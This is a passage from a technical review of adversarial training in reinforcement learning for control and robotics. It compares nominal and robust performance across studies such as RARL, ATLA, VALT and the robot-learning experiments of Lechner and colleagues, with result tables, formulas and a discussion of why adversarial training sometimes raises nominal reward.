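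Its results depended heavily on the task. On the single pendulum, CoDRA's nominal cost was 1.91, about three times DDPG's, although results varied so much between seeds that the gap from the best method is not statistically significant. A double pendulum is harder to balance, and the run ends with a penalty if it falls. There, CoDRA's nominal cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of DDPG's, so DDPG must have stopped far short of the nominal optimum. Replacing the adversary with random forces gave a cost of 0.91, better than DDPG but far worse than CoDRA, so the adversary contributed much more to the nominal gain here than in the driving experiments.

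CoDRA was also more robust on the double pendulum. Under a constant push of 4 units, the pendulum fell in 8 percent of episodes with CoDRA and in 54 to 100 percent with the five main alternatives. CoDRA did poorly when the lower link was light and the upper one heavy, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for action replacement.

In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall and weighing 20 kilograms. Their adversary pushes the robot's feet, alters the speed commands it receives and distorts its sense of which way is down, so it is partly an observation adversary. Training starts with 1,000 rounds without the adversary. The adversary and the controller then take turns learning, 200 rounds each, five times over.

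The controllers were tested in simulation on six commands, with no adversary, and the error measured how far the robot's motion strayed from the command. Adversarial training reduced the error by 14 to 30 percent when the robot walked sideways or turned on the spot, and raised it by 11 percent when it walked backwards. When the robot walked forwards, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.34, but mostly because the controller trained without an adversary fell over. The adversarial schedule includes 1,000 extra rounds for the controller, so if the other controller did not also get these rounds, longer training may account for some of the improvement.

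The adversarially trained controller also used more torque on average for every command, with an increase of 5 to 12 percent on the five commands that both controllers completed. The robust controllers for the boat and the small navigating robot acted more forcefully too. Tracking error doesn't measure this extra effort, which would continually drain more power from a battery-run robot.

Under steady pushes of up to 30 newtons on the torso, adversarial training raised the average time before a fall from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds in a 10-second test. When the speed command changed randomly, the controller trained with an adversary succeeded 98 percent of the time at the mildest setting and 73 percent at the harshest, compared with 100 and 12 percent for the controller trained without one. The physical robot also walked on varied terrain, but all the comparisons between controllers come from simulation.

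*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a small simulated drone following a path in winds of up to 7 metres per second, with an adversary that alters its aerodynamics. Over 1,000 trials, the learned controller's average path error was 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under the adversary. Its largest errors were about a third smaller than those of a conventional controller in both conditions. This comparison shows that the controller is robust, but measuring how adversarial training affects nominal performance would require comparing it in calm air with the same agent trained without the adversary.

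The last table compares each method with ordinary training of the same kind of agent, unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Adversary | Task | Nominal change | Robust change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Forces on body parts | HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer | Best policy +7%, +8%, −0.7%, −1.1% | Higher reward under a new adversary |
| Tessler and colleagues | Replaces or blends the action | MuJoCo tasks | Higher on most; lower on InvertedPendulum with replacement | Higher on most, under random actions |
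| Vinitsky and colleagues | One, adds to the action | Hopper | No separate figure | −7% over changed mass and friction |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Three, add to the action | Hopper | No separate figure | +73% over changed mass and friction |
| Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues | Adds to the action | Steering to goals | −18% goals reached | 0.96 to 5.72 goals under attack |
| Pan and colleagues | Drives one step in eleven | Car racing | Crash penalty 0.90 to 0.30 | Crash penalty 2.5 to 1.0 under attack |
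| Maslennikov and colleagues | Pushes feet, alters commands and gravity reading | Two-legged walking | Tracking error lower on five of six commands | 8.48 to 9.71 seconds before a fall |
| Lee and Lee | RARL forces | Single pendulum | Cost 0.61 to 0.59 | Cost 28.8 to 28.5 under a constant push |
| Lee and Lee | Replaces the action | Single pendulum | Cost 0.61 to 4.24 | Cost 28.8 to 43.3 under a constant push |
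| Lee and Lee | CoDRA forces | Double pendulum | Cost about 30 times lower | Cost 2.63 under a constant push, against 5.13 for RARL |

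## What happens to nominal reward when the adversary corrupts what the agent sees?

An adversary can also falsify the sensor readings without touching the robot or its motors. If a car's GPS is a few metres off, its controller steers as if the car had moved. In tests on simulated robots, agents trained to withstand such errors gained up to 41 percent in nominal reward on some tasks and lost up to 49 percent on others. For real and simulated robots that learn from human demonstrations, the results are mostly losses.

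### True states and false readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the model that later work uses. The adversary replaces the true state $s_t$ with a reading $\hat s_t$ from a permitted set $B(s_t)$. The agent acts on the reading, but the environment moves on from the true state:

$$\hat s_t \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

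The permitted set is usually a small box, so the adversary can change each sensor value by at most some radius $\varepsilon$. Most researchers use the same radii for the MuJoCo tasks: 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why robustness to corrupted observations might lower nominal reward. Two bridges cross a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. An agent that sees clearly should take the short bridge, but the wide one is safer in fog. An agent that always prepares for fog takes the long bridge even on clear days.

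Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example with three states. The policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward once the adversary swaps the readings, because it picks the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores the readings and the adversary can't affect it. They also prove that a problem with such an adversary may have no policy that is best from every starting state, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process.

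Robustness to false readings can also conflict with robustness to pushes. Suppose the boat from the earlier sections floats on calm water, but its position sensor is off by one unit, in a direction that alternates each step. A gain of 1, the best choice against pushes, makes the controller keep rowing in response to the false readings, at a cost of 5 per step. The LQR gain of 0.618 reduces the cost to 1. No constant gain has a lower worst case than LQR against sensor errors of up to one unit, because a constant error of one unit leaves the boat one unit off target at any gain, which also costs 1 per step.

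### A penalty on changes in the action

The first of the two main defences limits how much a false reading can change what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst adversary lowers a policy's expected total reward, from any state, by at most

$$\alpha \,\max_{s}\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}$$

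Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor (not the attenuation level), $R_{\max}$ is the largest single-step reward, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two action distributions assign to the same event. If no permitted reading changes the agent's behaviour much, no adversary can do much damage.

With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the total loss can't exceed 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about 1 percent. It motivates the defence but is far too loose to certify a typical agent.

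For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the training penalty comes down to

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \tfrac12\,\big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

The penalty is the largest squared change in the average action that any permitted reading can cause. Zhang and colleagues added versions of it to three standard algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used successor to TRPO), and reported that it noticeably raised nominal reward in a number of environments. Earlier researchers had fed attacked readings into ordinary training, which often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

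On the boat, the penalty would lower the gain, since a sensor error of $\varepsilon$ changes the input by $f\varepsilon$. Cutting the gain from 0.618 to 0.4 reduces that change by 35 percent and raises the average cost by 12 percent. A constant sensor error still leaves the boat one unit off target, because the penalty limits the agent's reaction at each step but doesn't limit how far a series of small errors can eventually move it.

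### Training with a learned adversary

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an adversary to choose the false readings that do the most harm over the long run. Against a fixed agent, this is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, its action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. On HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack had left an ordinary agent barely moving, with a reward of 489. The learned adversary made it run backwards, for a reward of −660.

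Their defence, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the agent and this adversary in turn, much as RARL does with an adversary that applies forces. The agent may also need a memory. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues let an adversary shift the agent's reported position by one cell. An agent that played perfectly with true readings then repeatedly walked into traps, even though it used a simple lookup table and had no neural network to fool. A policy with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary, because past readings helped it work out its true position. They therefore also tested agents with an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

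Each cell in the table gives the nominal reward, followed by the lowest reward under six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| PPO with penalty | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| PPO with an older attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 3469 / −672 | 5241 / 447 |
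| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA, LSTM, with penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

With the same adversary settings, the effect of the penalty alone varied by task. It raised nominal reward by 17 percent on Hopper, left it unchanged on Walker2d, and lowered it by 25 percent on Ant and 49 percent on HalfCheetah.

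The choice of baseline matters just as much. Without memory, ATLA earned 14 to 30 percent less than PPO on all four tasks. With memory, it earned 14 percent more than the matching PPO agent on Hopper, 41 percent more on Walker2d and 3 percent more on HalfCheetah, but 1 percent less on Ant. The Walker2d gain is largely due to a weak baseline, since PPO with an LSTM scored far below PPO without one. An engineer who wanted only nominal reward would pick the better of the two PPO agents. Compared with that agent, the combined method in the last row earned 4 percent more on Hopper, but 14 percent less on Walker2d, 13 percent less on HalfCheetah and 6 percent less on Ant.

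Differences of a few percent mean little here. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness, so each nominal figure comes from a single agent chosen by its reward under attack. The Hopper agents' rewards also varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 500 for both plain PPO and the combined method.

### Stronger attacks on the same agents

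The attacked rewards in the table were too optimistic. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the adversary into two parts. One part learns which way to push the agent's action, and the other calculates a false reading that pushes it that way. Ant has 111 state variables but only eight action variables, so learning a direction for the action is much easier than learning a complete false reading.

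Under this attack, the penalty-trained Ant agent's reward fell from 2511 to −1296, and the combined ATLA agent's fell from 3765 to 220. On Walker2d, agents trained by the same two methods kept less than two-fifths of the attacked reward in the table. The penalty-trained Ant agent had given up a quarter of its nominal reward for protection that failed against this stronger attack.

Sun and colleagues then used their adversary for alternating training, which they call PA-ATLA. Under the attacks they tried, the resulting agents had the highest worst-case reward on all four tasks, including 2986 on Ant. Their nominal reward was 2 to 9 percent higher than the combined ATLA agent's on every task. A stronger training adversary therefore made the agents more robust without reducing their nominal reward further.

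*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR, a method that does not need a trained adversary. WocaR calculates a range that contains every action a false reading could provoke, then trains a second value estimate that assumes the worst action in that range at every future step. The agent learns to keep both this estimate and its ordinary value high, and to resist false readings most strongly in states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

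They also tested it on Atari games, where the agent sees the screen and the adversary can change each pixel by 3/255 of its range. In BankHeist, WocaR lowered the nominal score from 1308 to 1220, or 7 percent. The WocaR agent's lowest score under the three attacks was 754, while the ordinary agent scored zero under one of them. In Pong, the ordinary and robust agents all scored 21 without an attack, which is the highest possible score, so no nominal gain was possible.

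### A high score that depends on accurate sensors

Nakanishi and colleagues brought these defences to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and so needs far fewer simulated steps than PPO. ATLA suits SAC poorly because ATLA's adversary has to train against the current version of the agent. Their method, VALT (virtual alternative training), uses the agent's own value estimate to work out which readings would be harmful, with no extra simulation. This works because the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its expected total reward is also the negative of the agent's.

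VALT comes in two versions. In VALT-EPS, the adversary picks the worst permitted reading with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise. In VALT-SOFT, it can pick any permitted reading, but a reading's probability rises exponentially as the agent's expected reward under it falls. The table again gives nominal reward and the lowest reward under attack, this time across eight attacks.

| Task | SAC | SAC with penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
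|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 |
| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 |
| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 |

The sharpest trade-off in this literature is on HalfCheetah. Ordinary SAC scored 10,985 with true readings and −51 under the worst attack. VALT-EPS lost 45 percent of the nominal reward but scored 4,647 under attack. On the other three tasks, both versions of VALT stayed within 5 percent of SAC's nominal reward. On Walker2d, the penalty alone raised the reward under attack from 337 to 5,180 and lowered the nominal reward by less than half a percent.

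The HalfCheetah loss also depends on which conditions the designer counts as nominal. Nakanishi and colleagues tested the agents with the adversary replaced by random sensor errors of the same maximum size. SAC's reward fell to 6,411, while VALT-EPS still earned 5,900. If real sensors are that noisy, the nominal loss from robustness is 8 percent instead of 45. On Ant, the same kind of noise cut SAC's reward from 6,583 to 996 but left VALT-SOFT's almost unchanged at 6,552, so the robust agent also did far better under random noise.

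They also retrained the PPO methods. On HalfCheetah, the penalty, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR all lowered nominal reward, by 5 to 26 percent. On Hopper, all but PA-ATLA raised it, by 15 to 22 percent. Most of these methods therefore lose nominal reward on HalfCheetah, but the size of the loss varies between experiments. The penalty lowered it by 5 percent here and by 49 percent in the 2021 experiments. Rewards under attack were unstable too. The retrained WocaR agent did worse under attack on Ant than plain PPO.

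### Robots that learn from demonstrations

All the agents above learn from rewards in a simulator. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot whose neural networks learned from labelled examples. The robot follows a person from about one metre away. One network reads hand gestures from a camera and switches the robot on or off. Another uses laser rangefinder scans to choose one of seven movement commands.

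A robot's gesture network was trained on 1,825 images against an adversary that could change each pixel by 0, 1 or 2 steps out of 255. Its accuracy on unaltered validation images was 98.4, 92.8 and 71.9 percent respectively. In robot tests across seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, misread gestures wrongly switched the robot on or off 2, 2 and 18 times. Even a very modest guarantee, against two-step changes that people cannot see, made the robot unreliable.

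For the rangefinder network, they used a stricter method, which guarantees that the robot will never drive forward when the scan shows an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The weakest of the three versions of this guarantee applied only if at least three neighbouring laser rays detected the obstacle. The middle version required only a single ray, and the strictest also covered a wider range of values for the remaining rays.

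| Guarantee | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Mildest | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Middle | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Strictest | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a guarantee completed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues found a scan that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Choosing between these controllers means weighing a rare and possibly dangerous failure against frequent failures at the robot's job.

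The gesture network's new errors were transient. It misread isolated images while reading very similar ones correctly, and these errors were spread over all seven scenarios. The rangefinder network's new errors were conditional, or concentrated in one kind of situation. With the mildest guarantee, the robot failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. With the middle one, it also failed to pass through a gate. Lechner and colleagues had predicted this from a theorem. If the network can't fit all its training data well, a guarantee inside one region pushes the errors outside it, where they tend to gather near the region's edge. For a robot that must never drive at an obstacle, that edge includes situations where it has to drive past one.

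A weakness of the gesture result is that the network trained at two steps per pixel failed to learn the robust task. It classified only 32.5 percent of its attacked training images correctly, about what guessing among three gestures would achieve. The researchers had retrained only its last few layers, which may have left it too little freedom to learn the task.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) checked whether newer techniques would change the earlier conclusion. They trained 456 models on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions and improved training procedures.

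In the driving task, networks learned to steer from a human driver's camera recordings. Each network then drove 400 times in a simulator, 200 in the summer and winter conditions it had trained on and 200 in autumn or at night. Most of the normally trained networks completed all their summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained with the larger adversarial budgets drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving in unfamiliar conditions worse, especially in autumn.

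For gestures, they retrained all layers and collected 459 new test images. The next table shows some of the results, with robust accuracy measured against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel. Weight perturbation also applies harmful changes to the network's weights during training.

| Network | Training budget, steps per pixel | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% |
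| ResNet50 | 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small transformer | 0 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | 0 | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | 8, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

According to the abstract, the loss of nominal accuracy outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude. These figures don't support that in percentage points, since ResNet50 at a budget of 4 lost 25 points of test accuracy and gained 75 points of robust accuracy. The introduction more narrowly compares the loss from adversarial training with the single-digit improvements from newer techniques. The rangefinder results fit that comparison better. Making the network sixteen times larger raised accuracy under the middle guarantee from 76.3 to 78.5 percent, while the larger network lost about 7 points to that guarantee and 31 to the strictest one. No network with a guarantee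 reached the 80 percent that the physical robot needed.

The large transformer is an exception to the general loss. Training with weight perturbation made it both more accurate and far more robust than ordinary training did. It was still 5 points less accurate than the small transformer with ordinary training, so a designer who cares only about nominal accuracy would avoid adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues took the result as a sign that larger models and combined techniques might eventually close the gap.

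Nakanishi and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025: on Walker2d, robustness barely reduced nominal reward. This does not overturn the robot results, because the tasks are so different. Their simulated walker receives 17 numbers describing its own body and learns by trial and error, whereas a camera-based robot has to extract what it needs from thousands of pixels and a fixed set of examples.

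### Brightness, blur and rotation

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) argues that adversarial training can also make agents worse at coping with natural changes in an image. She compares ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by two robust methods: the 2020 penalty and RADIAL, which uses calculated bounds on the network's output. She changes the screen's brightness and contrast, blurs, rotates or shifts it, changes its perspective, or adds compression artefacts. These changes can alter pixels by much more than the small radius the robust agents trained against.

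The clearest result comes from varying the strength of each change. A robust agent's score collapsed almost completely over a wide range of brightness shifts, while the ordinary agent's hardly changed. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas brightness shifts affect its broad, smooth components. Training against adversarial changes doesn't protect an agent from brightness shifts and, in her results, makes it more vulnerable to them.

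Korkmaz's results at fixed strengths are more mixed. She measures the impact of a change on a scale from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a fall to the lowest possible score. In BankHeist, blur hurt the robust, penalty-trained agent much less than the ordinary one, with impacts of 0.003 and 0.98. Most of the other impacts in BankHeist and Pong were above 0.95 for every agent. Korkmaz had chosen these strengths because they defeated ordinary agents, which leaves little room to see whether robust agents do worse.

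The autumn driving runs of Lechner and colleagues independently support Korkmaz's view, since adversarial training made those networks perform worse in conditions that no adversary had created. Researchers who develop robust agents have engaged with her view only briefly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge her earlier warning that robust agents may still be sensitive to new kinds of change, without disputing it. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats her conclusion that certified adversarial training limits generalisation, citing the 2023 experiments as evidence.

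## How can training against an adversary raise nominal reward at all?

Adversarial training raised nominal reward for some of the agents in the last two sections, by as much as 41 percent for one version of Walker2d. By contrast, a robust controller for a linear system never beats LQR under nominal conditions.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the nominal reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J^*$ the highest nominal reward that any policy can earn. The gain from adversarial training is then

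$$J(\pi_{\text{robust}}) - J(\pi_{\text{ordinary}}) = \big(J^* - J(\pi_{\text{ordinary}})\big) - \big(J^* - J(\pi_{\text{robust}})\big)$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so if the robust agent scores 400 points more, ordinary training must have stopped at least 400 points short of the optimum.

In linear-quadratic control, the engineer computes the optimum exactly, so the first bracket is zero and no improvement is possible. If a program instead learns to row the boat by trial and error and stops too early, at a gain of 0.4, its average cost is 1.81. The central controller at $\gamma^2 = 4$ has an average cost of 1.67, which is 8 percent lower, though still higher than LQR's.

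Training against an adversary also cannot raise nominal reward in the small grid world of Zhang and colleagues, because they solved it with policy iteration, an exact method for small problems, and the agent already reached its target and earned the full reward of 1. Training a neural network by gradient steps does not guarantee an optimal policy.

The argument depends on what counts as the same task. An agent with memory can choose from more policies than one without. Many algorithms also discount later rewards or add a bonus for random behaviour during training, so even a perfectly trained baseline may not maximize the total reward that researchers report.

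### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover a better one. DDPG learns a deterministic policy, so researchers add noise to make it explore. Tessler and colleagues trained their replacement version, in which an adversary sometimes takes over the action, without any added noise. On Hopper, this version still beat DDPG with the best noise scheme they found. The adversary's interruptions can evidently replace exploration noise, although this test used body masses not used in training, so it doesn't measure nominal reward.

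They also ran an experiment that separates exploration from the rest of the method. DDPG learns from stored experience, so the agent can collect data undisturbed while the learning updates still assume an adversary. For blending, where the adversary's action mixes with the agent's, most of the improvement remained, and collecting data under attack added only a little stability. For replacement, the improvement required both disturbed data and robust updates. Exploration therefore can't explain the blending result and is at most half of the explanation for replacement.

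Nakanishi and colleagues varied the share of HalfCheetah data that came from runs under attack. With no such data, the agent earned a high nominal reward, but its reward collapsed under strong attacks. They suggest that the agent had stored only favourable situations, so it learned to handle a single false reading from a stable position but not a series of them. The attacked runs made the agent more robust here but did not raise its nominal reward.

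In the racing experiments of Pan and colleagues, random interference prevented more crashes in undisturbed driving than an adversary did. The training schedule supports exploration as the explanation. All the agents reduced their own random actions to 2 percent by step 500,000. The interference began after that and raised the share of random actions to about 11 percent. The ordinary agent had almost stopped exploring by then, and it might have gained as much if its own random actions had declined more slowly.

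In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), replacing the adversary's false readings with nearly Gaussian noise also raised nominal reward, though it lowered reward under strong attacks. Lee and Lee's double pendulum is the main exception, since random forces there raised nominal reward much less than the adversary did. Ordinary training had mostly failed on that task, which may be why the agent learned more from harmful disturbances than from random ones.

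### Smoothing and regularisation

Regularisation means restricting or penalising a model during training so that it learns a simpler rule. In supervised learning, it narrows the gap between performance on the training examples and on new ones. Researchers usually test a simulated agent on the same task it trained on, so that gap should be small. Regularisation probably helps instead by making learning steadier or steering it away from bad policies.

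Tessler and colleagues interpret their results this way, and the blending experiment supports their interpretation, because changing the learning updates was enough to raise nominal reward. The boat example shows why blending could either help or hurt average performance. When blending weakens every stroke by 10 percent, a learner compensates with a larger gain. If ordinary training would have stopped at a gain of 0.4, blending raises the gain to 0.444 and cuts the average cost by 4 percent. But if ordinary training would have overshot to 0.7, blending raises the gain to 0.778 and increases the average cost by 3 percent.

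The penalty on changes in the action is a more direct test, since it smooths the policy without changing data collection. It raised PPO's nominal reward on Hopper but nearly halved it on HalfCheetah. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found a bug that makes some of this evidence harder to interpret. One way to compute the penalty is to search for the false reading that changes the action most. The search starts at the true reading, where the slope is zero, so it needs random noise to move away from that point. The original code multiplied that noise by an extra factor that was tiny early in training, and later projects copied the code. Agents trained with this code therefore got less smoothing at first than the published method describes.

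### Poor solutions and hard cases

Learning can settle on a mediocre policy that every small change makes worse, such as a hopping robot that stays upright by standing still. An adversary that keeps changing its attack might push the agent out of such a policy. Pinto and colleagues' results from 50 training runs per task fit this idea on Hopper and Swimmer, where adversarial training raised the average reward but not the best. The idea fits less well on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where the best adversarially trained policy also beat the best of 50 ordinary ones.

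A changing adversary can also lower performance. Tessler and colleagues normally gave the agent at least as many updates as the adversary. When they reversed the roles, performance fell, even though the theory of the replacement game says the order shouldn't matter. They suggest this happened because the agent received fewer updates or because the stronger adversary drove it more quickly to a poor solution.

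Pinto and colleagues compare their adversary to hard-example mining, which trains a classifier mostly on the examples it gets wrong. If $\rho$ is an agent's total reward under randomly varying conditions, they want to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big]$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is the reward that only a fraction $\alpha$ of conditions fall below. This is the average over the worst cases. Finding those cases by random sampling wastes most of the runs, whereas an adversary seeks them out.

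However, RARL collects separate batches of training runs for the protagonist and the adversary in each iteration, and Pinto and colleagues trained RARL and TRPO for the same number of iterations. If TRPO used one batch of the same size per iteration, RARL ran the simulator at least twice as much. The comparison can't show that training on hard cases uses samples more efficiently.

The methods also differ in computing time. When Andam and colleagues trained agents for two million steps each on HalfCheetah, ATLA took 2.1 times as long as plain PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. An engineer could have used the extra time to train an ordinary agent for longer, or to train several and keep the best.

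Tuning can also favour the robust method. Tessler and colleagues considered 60 combinations of five adversary strengths, four update ratios and three exploration schemes, while their baseline had no adversary settings to vary, leaving only the three exploration schemes. Even if all 60 combinations were equally good, the highest-scoring one would benefit from luck. If results are normally distributed, the best of 60 is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.8 for the best of three. This concern applies mainly to Hopper, because they didn't retune for the other tasks.

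### Baselines that are already robust

Some ordinary algorithms include a degree of robustness without any adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family that includes SAC, rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour random:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how unpredictable the action is, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this objective is closely related to a worst-case objective.

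A single decision among $n$ actions shows how, with $\beta = 1$. Let an adversary who knows the policy lower the reward of each action $a$ by $u(a)$, subject to $\log \sum_a e^{u(a)} \le \log n$. A negative $u(a)$ raises the reward. The adversary does the most harm by choosing $u(a) = \log\big(n\,\pi(a)\big)$, which takes the most from the actions the agent prefers. The agent's expected reward is then

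$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \log n$$

Since $\log n$ is a constant, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

Eysenbach and Levine give an example with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. An agent that always picks the better action earns 2, but an adversary can reduce this to 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time and earns 1.73 without the adversary and 1.62 with it. Compared with always picking the better action, it earns 13 percent less nominal reward and 24 percent more in the worst case. The usual trade-off returns here because always picking the better action already gives the highest possible nominal reward.

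*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already made the link to robust rewards. It also proves a converse, that for any set of possible rewards there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is robust over the whole set. Constructing that reward requires knowing the robust policy, so the result doesn't make that policy easier to find.

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem covers changes in the dynamics. A change in the dynamics makes some runs more likely and others less, which has much the same effect on the expected total as changing the rewards along those runs. The guarantee requires training on a more pessimistic reward,

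$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\big[s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and all rewards are positive. The logarithm makes a fall from 2 to 1 as bad as a fall from 200 to 100. The second term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain, and it drops out if the noise is the same everywhere. Maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case objective for the original reward $r$. The set of changes it covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger bonus gives a broader guarantee.

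The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary SAC is robust for the reward it trains on, and it covers a different set of changes from H-infinity control. The experiments are still encouraging. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, agents with small and large entropy bonuses all did well undisturbed, but only those with the largest bonus still did well when the researchers moved the puck a long way mid-episode. On the changed-mass tests of Tessler and colleagues, maximum-entropy training with a large bonus did at least as well as both action-robust methods.

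A nominal gain over DDPG or TRPO may therefore shrink against a well-tuned maximum-entropy baseline, which already explores more and avoids relying on one precise sequence of actions. The robust agents that Nakanishi and colleagues built on SAC are consistent with this, since none gained more than about 3 percent in nominal reward. SAC's performance still collapsed when an adversary falsified its readings, a kind of attack the theorem doesn't cover.

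### How many runs a small gain needs

Most of the nominal gains in this literature are below 20 percent and come from a handful of training runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how far such comparisons can mislead. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows little training, and then drew small samples of runs to imitate published experiments. They found that it took 50 to 100 runs to estimate median scores on this benchmark with acceptable uncertainty, while researchers typically use 3 to 10.

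Agarwal and colleagues compared one algorithm with itself on separate sets of runs and found that differences of 20 percent could appear even with 100 runs in each set. Reporting rules also affected comparisons. One algorithm, CURL, had looked better than another, DER, partly because its published scores used the maximum over training instead of the final result. When scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs and needs fewer runs to stabilize.

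These figures are for medians over many games, so they don't carry over directly to one MuJoCo task. For a rough calculation for a single task, suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 10 percent of the mean reward. With three seeds per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 8 percent, so a real gain of 5 percent could not be reliably distinguished from noise. Detecting it four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 63 seeds per method.

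Comparing methods by their best runs also distorts the results, because it favours the less consistent method. If one method averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of 300, and another averages 3,100 with a standard deviation of 100, the best of 50 runs would be around 3,670 for the first and 3,320 for the second. Adversarial training made results on Hopper more consistent, which may be why its best Hopper policy was no better than TRPO's. Reporting the agent with median robustness, as Zhang and colleagues did, at least avoids reporting an unusually lucky run.

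### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test would compare several kinds of training on the same tasks, with the same network and the same tuning effort for each:

| Training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the adversary's share of simulation and computing time added | Too little training |
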